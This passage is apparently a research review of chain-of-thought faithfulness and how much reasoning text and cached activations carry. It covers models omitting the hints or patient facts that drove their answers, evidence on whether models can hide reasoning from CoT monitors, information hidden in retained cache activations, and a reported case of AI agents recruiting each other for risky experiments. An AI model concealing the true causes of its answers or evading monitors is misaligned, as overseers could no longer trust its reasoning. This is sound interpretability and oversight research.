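Most models passed almost every time, whatever the change. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model coped worst. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps with reasoning in between, the two strongest models still got more than 99% right. (The wrong step that the paper prints as an example is actually correct, so some of these edits may have been milder than intended.)

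Unlike Lanham and colleagues' model with the television figures, these models mostly didn't follow the edits. But the edits did change the computation that followed. Normally, about 15% of the models' sentences expressed doubt. This share jumped right after an edit and fell back to normal within about five sentences. A Wikipedia paragraph also made the chains between 53% and 665% longer, depending on the model. The final answer stayed the same, but a process can reach the same answer from a different state, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the prediction of Levy and colleagues.

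It is harder to say how the models repaired the errors. In the cup example, a model could recover the true order CDEBA in several ways:

- It could apply all three swaps again from the start.
- It could take the unedited line CBADE and apply the last two swaps.
- It could find the lost order elsewhere in the text, for example in a remark that E is now in the middle.
- It could use its activations from the position just before the edit, where it had already computed the correct line. Zhang, Du and colleagues saw this in their small model after training it on false states.

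In the first case, the model does not rely on the written state. In the next two, the state is spread over more text than the edited line, and in the last, part of it is not in the text. A correct final answer is possible in all four cases.

In some of the repairs, the model clearly went back to the question. One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The researchers inserted a false rule in which the difference was 10. The model flagged the error, restated the problem with the correct 12 and continued from there. Von Recum and colleagues also asked models to find the first mistake in a finished chain. One task involved shuffled objects, much like the cups, and a model that can check a written order against the list of swaps can also correct it. On this task, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B found the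 first mistake in 94.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

The length of the chains suggests that the models did not usually restart completely. The edits came halfway through on average, so if the models had redone everything before the edit, their chains should have grown by about half. After a wrong step, the chains grew by only 9–32% in eight of the nine models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a second attempt can be shorter than the first.

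The choice of problems also makes repair more likely. Even the smallest model could solve all of them, so they were probably easy for the larger ones. On problems at the limit of its ability, a model would be less able to repair its reasoning by going back to the question. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts single steps to find where in a chain they influence the answer most, is similarly restricted to chains that ended in a correct answer.

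Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's chain after an edit at 30% of its length.

| Chain started by | Finished by the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Finished by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The 1.5-billion-parameter model | 65.3% passed | 97.1% passed |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% passed | 99.3% passed |

The result depended almost entirely on which model finished the chain. When a much stronger model wrote the first 30%, the small model improved by less than two percentage points. Perhaps that part of the chain contains little progress, or perhaps the small model couldn't use it.

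Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, though the losses were usually small. The paraphrases kept the content but removed much of the hesitation. The models then continued in the same confident style, with about half as much doubt as usual, and seven of the nine wrote shorter chains. Because the original and the paraphrase meant the same to a reader but led to different continuations, the state must include more than that meaning.

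### Continuing from the end of the text

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, ran a large-scale restarting test with a method called Delethink. The model first writes up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The program then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 reasoning tokens (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096. The model writes another 4,096 tokens, and the program deletes again. Five rounds produce about 24,000 tokens, but the model never sees more than about 8,000 at a time.

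The program also clears the KV cache at every cut and reprocesses the kept text, so only that text carries information forward. In Memento, another system that erases reasoning, cached activations remain after the text is erased.

Models could already follow this procedure without being trained for it. Before such training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 24,000 tokens was equally accurate with and without deletion. The next table compares three models that had not been trained for the procedure on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

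| Parameters | AIME, full chain | AIME, with deletion | GPQA, full chain | GPQA, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 37.2% | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% | 71.8% | 55.6% | 57.5% |

Full chains stopped at 32,000 tokens, while models with deletion could keep going for longer, so their higher scores on AIME don't mean that forgetting improves reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model that never sees a long text behaves as if it still had plenty of room.

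The kept text is also large for a state. They estimate that 8,000 tokens fill about 20 textbook pages, so the model keeps about ten pages. They therefore varied the amount kept between 1,000 and 7,000 tokens but left the chunks at 8,000. This made almost no difference for the three models in the table. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can handle much longer texts, did better on AIME and programming problems when it kept more text.

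If 1,000 tokens are enough, the necessary state could be quite small. But the models also kept the question, so a model that lost track of its reasoning could start over, and several attempts are more likely to succeed than one. The flat results fit both explanations, because the comparison didn't test fewer than 1,000 tokens. A run that kept only the question and had the same total number of tokens would show how much of the accuracy comes from fresh attempts.

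Crosswords gave clearer evidence that deletion can remove something the model needs, since the model has to keep track of the grid and the words it has already found. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which weren't trained for deletion, did about as well with deletion as without it on 7 × 7 grids, but worse on 14 × 14 grids. The clues were still in the question, but words from earlier chunks could disappear if the model hadn't repeated them. On other tasks, the two models kept most of their accuracy with 16,000-token chunks, and GPT-OSS-120B lost more with 8,000-token chunks.

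Aghajohari and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model with deletion on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. After 1,000 training steps, the model was slightly more accurate than one trained similarly on full chains of up to 24,000 tokens. It also kept improving as it was allowed to write more, up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model stopped improving at about the length it had trained on.

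They describe the trained model as learning to write a state near the end of each chunk, but their main results measure accuracy and don't show how the text near the cuts changed. The untrained model already lost nothing at 24,000 tokens, so most of the improvement within that limit probably came from better mathematical reasoning, which training on full chains also produced. Training made a clearer difference when the chunks were very short. With 2,000 tokens per chunk, of which 1,000 carried over, untrained models hardly ever reached an answer within the limit. The trained model learned to make progress, but still did worse than versions with longer chunks.

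### Continuing from summaries and results

Delethink carries forward the last part of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In *InftyThink* (2025), Yan, Shen and colleagues instead had the model write a summary to carry forward, as in the summarised chains of Brösamle and Eckstein. Each new round starts with only the question and the newest summary, and the final round ends with an answer.

Yan and colleagues taught several models this format by fine-tuning them on 333,000 examples. To make the examples, a program divided 220,000 long chains into segments of up to 4,000 tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised the progress after each segment. The team compared the resulting models with the same models fine-tuned on the original chains.

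| Model | MATH500, full chain | MATH500, summaries | GPQA, full chain | GPQA, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% | 91.3% | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% | 82.3% | 41.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9% | 93.1% | 57.4% | 59.4% |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose, except for a slight loss for the largest of these models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Part of the gain may come from avoiding the length limit, which full chains often hit before they reach an answer. This tests sufficiency more strictly than Delethink in one respect, because the original reasoning survives only through the summary. But the models had learned the format from hundreds of thousands of examples, so the results don't show that summaries from a model without this training would be enough.

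Another model also wrote the training summaries in ordinary language, so a reader has some reason to expect them to contain the results they seem to contain, though sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee it. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to reason in the same way through reinforcement learning, which can change a summary in whatever way makes the final answer more likely to be right.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, let the model itself mark what to erase. It writes one marker before it starts on a subproblem, a second between its working and the result, and a third after the result. As soon as the third marker appears, the program deletes the working and all three markers:

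context + working + result → context + result

If the result is itself part of the working for a larger problem, the program later deletes it too. For example, to find out whether a logical formula can be true, the model assumes that its first variable is true and works through the consequences. If this fails, the model keeps only a record of the failure and tries "false". This resembles function calls in a computer program, which also return a result and free the memory they used.

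Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on traces from a conventional algorithm. They compared erasing with ordinary chains of thought on satisfiability problems like the one above and on a harder variant with quantifiers, which also asks whether a formula holds for every value of certain variables. The figures are for formulas with ten variables.

| | Satisfiability | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
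| Longest text without erasing | 13,804 tokens | 151,661 tokens |
| Longest text with erasing | 2,507 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Accuracy of ordinary chains | 50% | 73% |
| Accuracy with erasing | 100% | 100% |

Erasing helped when the full record became long, but with up to six variables, ordinary chains also worked well. A model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of Einstein's puzzles, which are logic puzzles about five houses and their owners. After deleting the working before each result, the program recomputes the result's cached activations so that they can't carry information from the deleted text forward.

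In these tasks, the kept text is much smaller than the history and is enough to continue correctly. But the algorithm behind the training traces already specified what each subproblem should return, as with the small models in the previous section. It is much less clear what can safely be deleted from an ordinary proof. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule with an external memory, so the written state includes the contents of that memory as well as the text in the context.

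### Clusters of reasoning steps

None of these experiments produces a list of states or a transition rule for natural-language reasoning. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to obtain both statistically. They divided chains into steps and represented each step by the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix, which contains the dot products of all pairs of token vectors in the step. They then clustered steps with similar eigenvalues and treated each cluster as a state.

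The order of the clusters in many chains can be used to estimate how often each cluster follows another. If 60 of 100 steps in cluster A lead directly to a step in cluster B, the estimated probability of moving from A to B is 0.6. These probabilities define a first-order Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Yu and colleagues used this model to simulate sequences of steps and found consistent paths across tasks and models.

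The result resembles a state machine whose states only describe the steps. The eigenvalues measure how the token vectors in a step are spread out, and they don't change if all the vectors rotate together. They may distinguish kinds of steps, but there is no reason to expect them to identify a particular result. Two lines with different cup orders could easily be in the same cluster, although they require different continuations.

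Fitting a Markov chain to data also doesn't show that the process is Markovian, because one can estimate transition probabilities for any sequence. What a model does after a checking step depends on whether the check found an error, and the same cluster could contain checks that found an error and checks that didn't. A simple test would be whether the previous cluster helps predict the next one when the current cluster is known. If it does, the current cluster is not a sufficient state.

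Yu and colleagues' evidence consists of visualisations and simulated paths, which show regularities in what models write. Testing whether the clusters have a causal role would require swapping a step for another from the same cluster and letting the model continue. If the clusters were states, the swap would not change the probability of any later cluster.

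## When the words mean something else to the model

If a model restarts from a short summary and still finds the answer, the question and summary together must have contained everything it needed. But a person reading the same summary may learn less than the model, or something false. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, to distinguish these two possibilities.

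Each Catalan number depends on the earlier ones. To get the next, a program multiplies the first number by the last, the second by the second to last, and so on, and then adds up the products. After 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, this gives

1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

Levy and colleagues imagine two variants of a function that computes one number per call and appends it to a sequence, which serves as its written state. One variant computes two numbers per call, writes down only the second, and recomputes the unwritten numbers whenever it needs them. The other adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads.

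| Written sequence | What a literal reader misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 | The rule that produces each number |
| 1, 5, 42 | The rule and every other number |
| 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 | The rule and the value of every number |

(For the variant that writes only every second number, the paper gives the values 1, 2, 5, which don't match its description.) In all three cases, the function can continue from the sequence. A reader of the second sequence learns nothing false but sees only half of the results, while a reader of the third gets every number wrong.

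Even the first sequence doesn't show which rule produced it. Each Catalan number is also a simple multiple of the one before, so another program could write the same six numbers but compute 42 from the 14 alone, by multiplying it by 3.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

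In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed misleading cues without mentioning them. In some of these tests, the prompt attributed an answer to an expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hints on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

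Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. When the hint was the user's suggested answer, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

These rates also depend on the counting method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The difference between 25% and 89.9% is therefore not a reliable measure of progress since 2025.

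It also matters which text researchers examine, because a model's reasoning can reveal far more than its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. But a keyword search doesn't show whether the model relied on the hint or only mentioned it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a chain may mention a hint while checking the answer even if the hint played no part in the reasoning, and argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

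If the chain is a state, omissions like these are unsurprising. The hint is still in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to copy it into the chain. In the cup task, a user's remark that the final order is probably CDEBA could influence the model's answer without changing any line of its chain. The chain would then be a correct and sufficient state but would omit one cause of the answer.

A hint that takes some work to use seems harder for a model to leave out of its reasoning. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that GPT-4o acknowledged hints 5–16% of the time and Gemini 2 Flash 22–56%, depending on the problem set. Hints given as equations appeared in the reasoning far more often than hints given as plain answers. A model can copy a plain answer in one pass but may have to solve an equation in writing.

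### Training on traces from other problems

A chain that omits a hint may still use every word in its ordinary sense. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text needs that sense to be useful. In *Beyond Semantics*, they trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search for a path by A\*, and the path itself. A\* is a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program can replay such a log and detect invalid steps, such as a move into a wall.

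They then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but had a log from a different maze. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial word problems and a 124-million-parameter model. The next table shows how often the models answered correctly. The word-problem models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

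| Task | Trained without traces | Trained on correct traces | Trained on traces from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Word problems, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Word problems, 20 operations | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces worked as well as correct ones and far better than none. When the training and test mazes could contain loops, models trained on irrelevant traces did much better than those trained on correct ones (89.1% compared with 56.2%). But in the word problems, irrelevant traces were slightly worse than none. The model could solve short problems without useful written steps, but on long ones it did little better than always answering 0, which is right about 15% of the time. So the maze result doesn't show that the content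 of a trace is generally unimportant.

The irrelevant logs probably aren't a private code either. In training, the logs contained no information about the mazes they were paired with, so learning to imitate them wouldn't teach a model to store information about its own maze there. This model is more like the cup model that writes "done" after every swap than the one that shifts the letters. The logs might help by giving the network more positions at which to compute, or by teaching it something about mazes in general, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

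Puduppully and colleagues also tested traces that were closer to a code. They shuffled all the tokens in the first part of each training trace, which kept the names and numbers but made that part impossible to follow. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as without a trace, although none of its traces passed the automatic check. Later steps could use results from the scrambled part, but the readable remainder probably accounted for much of the accuracy. When every sentence was scrambled, accuracy on problems with up to 15 operations fell to 66.6%, well below that of the model trained without traces.

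These experiments show that a model can answer correctly, and sometimes benefit from its trace, even when the trace doesn't mean what it appears to mean. They don't show that ordinary models use words this way, because the researchers built the mismatch into the training data, and most of the models had never learned from ordinary text.

Some evidence also comes from pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that models did better at a question-answering task when fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps than when fine-tuned on correct ones.

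*Shape of Thought* offers two less radical explanations for such results. Incorrect traces often contain many valid steps, and a model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own. Training on human solutions worked better after a language model had paraphrased them, which supports the second explanation. But these explanations can't fully account for the maze results, where the entire log belonged to a different problem.

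### The argument from pretraining

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. In such text, the phrase "carry the 1" usually comes before a sum that includes the 1. A model that interpreted the phrase differently would predict the next line less accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the effect of this training a natural language prior, and argue that a model's use of words in its chain of thought should therefore resemble ours.

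Levy and colleagues consider this hypothesis plausible, though they reject shared meaning as a general assumption. A private code would depart from the patterns the model learned in pretraining, or require extra computation to write and read. Subtracting 10 is easy for the Catalan function, but a language model would first have to learn such a code, and ordinary text gives it little reason to.

Pretraining may make a model's chain of thought show its method as well as its results. People often write down why they take a step, and models imitate this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore think a chain of thought can often serve as an explanation, whereas a bare sequence of intermediate values can't.

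Another argument for trusting the text applies when the model can't answer without it. On an easy question, the model may settle on an answer in one pass and then write a justification that has no effect on that answer. On a hard question, later steps have to use the earlier ones, so a false step is likely to spoil the answer. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this case and reports that models struggled to hide their reasoning on such tasks while still doing them well.

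This argument fits the experiments with edited chains, where models depended most on their text when they couldn't solve the problem without it. It also weakens the evidence from hints, because a model can repeat a suggested answer without a chain.

### Unmentioned causes in necessary chains

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues looked for omissions in tasks where the model did need its chain. In one task, the model had to diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without a chain.

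To measure the influence of a fact, they removed it from the prompt and compared 1,000 chains with the fact to 1,000 without it. If the model is right with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, then the fact must have contributed to at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if accuracy is 50% with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%. Another model then read the chains and judged how often they actually used the fact in their reasoning. If the chains reported every important influence, this would happen in at least a share R of the correct answers.

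The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These factors almost never appeared as reasons in the chains of thought. Bürger and colleagues also found clear omissions of age and sex in a second medical task.

The model might need the chain to reach a diagnosis even if the patient's sex affected only the final choice. To check this, the researchers took chains the model had written without a given fact, then added the fact to the prompt. They kept the chain and its activations fixed and had the model answer at the point where it had originally settled on a diagnosis. Added this way, the patient's sex had only about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore depended on the fact being present while the model wrote its chain, when a fact can affect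 which possibilities the model considers even if the model never mentions it as a reason.

This finding doesn't contradict Emmons and colleagues' result, because the two groups required different things to be visible. Emmons and colleagues probably used tasks in which the hidden reasoning took many written steps, whereas a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any step devoted to it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes visible when the model must spend enough consecutive passes mainly on processing it, but they haven't tested this. Their models had at most 31 billion parameters, and the comparison assumes that any fact with a measurable overall effect is important enough for a good chain to mention.

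### Reinforcement learning and legibility

Later training, such as reinforcement learning on outcomes, might change what the tokens are for, which would weaken the argument from pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that such training has shaped current models' chains of thought much less than pretraining has, but they think a large increase in it could make the text less interpretable. Both claims are judgements about training rather than measurements of recent models.

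Valmeekam and colleagues observed such a change in one of their maze models after continuing its training with rewards that depended only on the path. On mazes that could contain loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid search log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But in a model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and about 98% of the logs for correct paths stayed valid. Rewarding only the answer can therefore let the text lose its original meaning, but doesn't always. The invalid logs may also contain mistakes rather than a new code.

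Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a paraphrase test for language models. If a model uses only the meaning a human reader would find, paraphrasing its reasoning shouldn't reduce its accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues saw small losses after paraphrasing, but these could come from the change in style. In 2025, Fabien Roger tried to avoid this problem by fine-tuning models on original or paraphrased reasoning before comparing them. He found little sign that the original wording contained hidden information on mathematics problems, but this result may not hold for models trained since then.

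In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an investigation of a large group of AI agents. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and described how they coordinated and recruited one another for risky experiments. Puduppully and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how people now use reasoning traces. It is encouraging that the reasoning of at least some recent systems was readable enough for outsiders to reconstruct a complicated sequence of events. But readable text can still leave out causes, as the medical chains did.

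### A usable state and a faithful explanation

In one of Puduppully and colleagues' word problems, a line can hold the correct state for the next step and still be a wrong explanation. Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). To find the number of organs per manatee, the model should add 21 glands and 18 ilea, which gives 16 because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23. A model that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea also gets 16. The next step needs only this result, so the mistake does no harm here, but the same method would fail if the numbers of manatees and glands differed.

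These errors became common on problems longer than those in training. Even for a model trained only on correct traces, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces when the problems took 23 operations, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. In about half of these invalid traces, the equations were well formed and the arithmetic was right, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the equations with the problem.

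A reader can also infer too much from a correct trace. Models trained on these problems computed only the quantities the question needed, just as their training traces did. Earlier researchers took the models' selectivity as evidence of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40.2% of its traces for problems with 15 operations contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on the original traces.

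Levy and colleagues see a tension between the text's two roles. It has to contain what the next steps need when it serves as state, and report what caused the earlier steps when it serves as an explanation. The same tokens serve both roles, so making them a clear account for human readers might remove information that the computation needs.

The two roles overlap when the reason for one step is also an input to the next. In column addition, the carry explains why the next digit is one higher, and the model also needs it to compute that digit. In the medical task, the patient's sex may lead the model to name a particular disease, but once the name is in the chain, the model can continue without writing down the reason for it.

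## What cached activations carry besides the text

The KV cache may hold results that the model computed from a fact it never wrote in its reasoning, and the model can use those results when processing later tokens. Levy and colleagues argue that the cache contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the tokens. Both claims are true in ordinary generation, because the cache saves the model from repeating work without adding information beyond the text. Levy and colleagues' claim fails only when a program deletes part of the text but keeps activations that the model computed from it.

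### Information and finished work

Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, proves a version of the claim. If the weights are fixed and nothing in the forward pass is random, the keys and values at position i are a function of the tokens up to that position:

KV_i = F(t_1, ..., t_i)

With practically any trained model, someone who has the weights could also recover the tokens from the cache, because different tokens produce different keys in the first layer. The cache and the tokens therefore contain the same information. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this on six small models by generating 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs were identical.

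Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *KV-PRM*, where they argue that the cache is denser than text by a factor that grows with d / log |V|. Here d is the length of the model's vectors and |V| is the size of its vocabulary. The ratio is about 250 for vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, but it describes how much the cache could hold. The proof treats the text as decoded from the cache and leaves out that the model computed the cache from the text.

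Their system scores a piece of reasoning by running one extra token over the existing cache, which reuses computation that the usual method repeats by processing the whole text again. The scores were about as useful as the usual method's for choosing between solutions and took up to 5,000 times less computation.

### Conclusions that no token states

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how much finished work a cache can contain before the model writes anything. In one example, the prompt gives a rule that the model may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", then an order's status and some more text. After the model processed the prompt, Li changed the status to "shipped" and updated only the keys and values at the status itself. The model still acted on the old status.

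Li then replaced other parts of the cache. A score of 1 means the decision changed as much as it would after a fresh run on the new prompt.

| Part of the cache that Li replaced | Change in the decision |
|---|---|
| The status alone | About 0 in most models, 0.14 in Mistral 7B |
| Everything after the status | 1 |
| The eight most influential later positions | 0.74–0.79 |
| Eight random later positions | At most 0.035 |

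The last two rows come from two Qwen models and one Llama model. In tests on Gemma and Mistral models, random positions had much more effect (0.48, compared with 0.95 for the most influential positions), so the effect is less concentrated in those models.

The influential positions were often punctuation marks and line breaks, which don't state any decision. To test whether they held only a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the activations of the later positions into the other run transferred the whole reversal, while copying those of the changed word transferred none of it. A simple classifier could also read the decision from the later positions about twelve layers before it settled at the last position. This suggests that the model had computed the answer early and stored it, rather than storing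 only a copy of the changed word.

The model followed such a stored result even when it was wrong. When Li inserted activations from the opposite decision, the model's answer contradicted the status in its prompt.

But when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a chain of thought first, updating the status alone was enough to correct the decision, apparently because the model attended to the status again while writing. Li found that the effect varied a good deal between models.

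In the cup task, a model could similarly work out the order CDEBA while reading the list of swaps and store it in the cached activations at the full stop after the last swap. Like a written cup order, the stored order adds no information to the list, but a reader of the text can't tell that the model has already worked it out.

### Why every read uses up a layer

A stored result can only feed into higher layers, so a calculation inside the cache eventually runs out of layers. The table shows where each cup order first becomes available in a four-layer model, assuming each layer can apply one swap to an order from an earlier position.

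| | At swap 1 | At swap 2 | At swap 3 | At swap 4 | At swap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | | | | Order after 4 swaps | No layer left |
| Layer 3 | | | Order after 3 swaps | | |
| Layer 2 | | Order after 2 swaps | | | |
| Layer 1 | Order after 1 swap | | | | |

Each read carries information at least one position to the right and one layer up. A longer text adds positions but no layers, so 100,000 cached positions allow no more sequential steps than five do. An order enters the bottom layer at the next position only if the model writes it as a token.

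Deleting parts of the cache restricts these reads further. In *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, Wang (2026) studies a chain of k pointers, each of which gives the position of the next. If every layer can read only s cached positions, the same ones for all queries, the number of positions that can influence the answer grows by at most s per layer, so following the chain takes at least about k/s layers. For 1,000 pointers and 20 positions per layer, that is at least about 50 layers, whereas Sanford and colleagues' construction, which can read the whole cache, needs 12. Wang also conjectures a stricter limit for narrow or low-precision models.

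### Deleting the text and keeping the activations

Suppose a model works through three swaps, then writes the summary "three swaps done". A program deletes the working and the list of swaps but keeps the summary. A reader of the remaining text can't tell the order of the cups. But the model computed the keys and values of the word "done" while it could still attend to the working, so they may contain the order CDEBA. Magarshak's function still gives these keys and values, but its input must now include deleted tokens.

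Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *MEMENTO* by fine-tuning several open models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a summary, or memento, after each. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. Once a summary is complete, the program removes the block from the cache but keeps the summary's keys and values. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 75.2% for the original model, and its peak cache size was about half as large.

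To test whether the retained activations mattered, the researchers ran a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in two ways. In both, the model summarized each block of reasoning while it could still attend to the block, and the program then deleted the block. The program kept the summaries' cached keys and values in the first, but in the second it cleared the cache and recomputed them from the question and the summaries alone. After each deletion, the model therefore had the same text to continue from, but different activations.

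| Keys and values of the summaries | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | 66.1% | 64 |
| Recomputed without the blocks | 50.8% | 8 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 15.3-point gap equals between four and five problems. The lower figure is less precise because it comes from 240 answers and the higher one from 1,920. Even with 240 answers, random variation between attempts gives a standard error of at most about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap could still be quite different on other problems or with another model.

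A more serious complication is that the model never practised continuing from recomputed summaries, because every summary could attend to its own block during fine-tuning. Part of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar activations rather than missing information. The InftyThink models, which learned to restart from summaries alone, mostly did as well as models with full chains. The Memento result shows that this particular model relied on the retained activations, but not that a written summary could never have replaced them. A fairer comparison would also fine-tune a copy of the model on recomputed summaries.

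*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports a similar effect for facts that change over time, such as a deadline that someone later moves. The old deadline may still matter for a question about an earlier agreement. On multi-step questions about the past, recomputing the cache from the retained text lowered accuracy by 20–41 points, while moving the existing keys and values closer together made little difference.

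### Passcodes in deleted blocks

Kontonis and colleagues also tested what the retained activations contain. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning trace and ran the model over the trace, deleting each block after its summary as usual. The summaries didn't mention the passcode. The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the five digits from a summary's keys and values, and tested it on passcodes that weren't in its training data. The table shows the percentage of digits it predicted correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

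| Summary | Could it attend to the passcode? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it came before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the program had deleted the block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The passcode had to reach the third summary in two steps. Tokens in the second summary attended to the passcode, which changed their activations in higher layers. Tokens in the third block or summary then attended to the second summary, whose keys and values were still in the cache. Each step takes a layer, so the signal should be weak near the bottom of the network. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8% of the digits right from the third summary's keys and values at the fourth layer, and 26.5% at the last of the 36 layers.

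In a small four-layer model, the probe's accuracy fell from 26.2% one block after the digits to about 13% seven blocks after. Information about the digits can travel seven blocks despite the model having only four layers because the program keeps all summaries, so a late summary can still read the first one computed from the digits. The text may also explain part of the remaining signal, because it contained cumulative sums. If these continued from block to block, later sums would depend on the deleted digits.

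The third summary may contain little information about the passcode. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, 26.7% accuracy implies at least 0.8 bits of information about it, out of 16.6. The true amount could be higher, because the probe may miss some of it. But a probe can also find information that the model never uses, and nothing in this experiment required the model to use the passcode.

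*AbridgeKV* (2026) tests whether a model can use information stored in cached activations. When a block is deleted, only its learned pause tokens remain. These tokens mean nothing to a reader, so anything the model retains from the block must be in their activations. The model recalled a value planted in a deleted block in 73% of cases, compared with 98% with the full cache. It did no worse after eight compressions than after one. It never recalled the value when the block's pause tokens were also removed.

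The model also used these activations in its own solutions. When it reused a number from a compressed block, it gave the number's later digits an average probability of 0.99. Removing the pause tokens, or replacing their activations with another block's, lowered this to about 0.69. Since replacement had as large an effect as removal, it apparently mattered which block the activations came from. Kontonis and colleagues' recomputation test has no such control.

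### Cache size and the information in deleted text

A cache takes far more memory than the text it was computed from. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 2 bytes. The figures below for the Llama and DeepSeek models come from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), and the one for Qwen comes from Kontonis and colleagues.

| Model | Cache per token |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 520,000 bytes |
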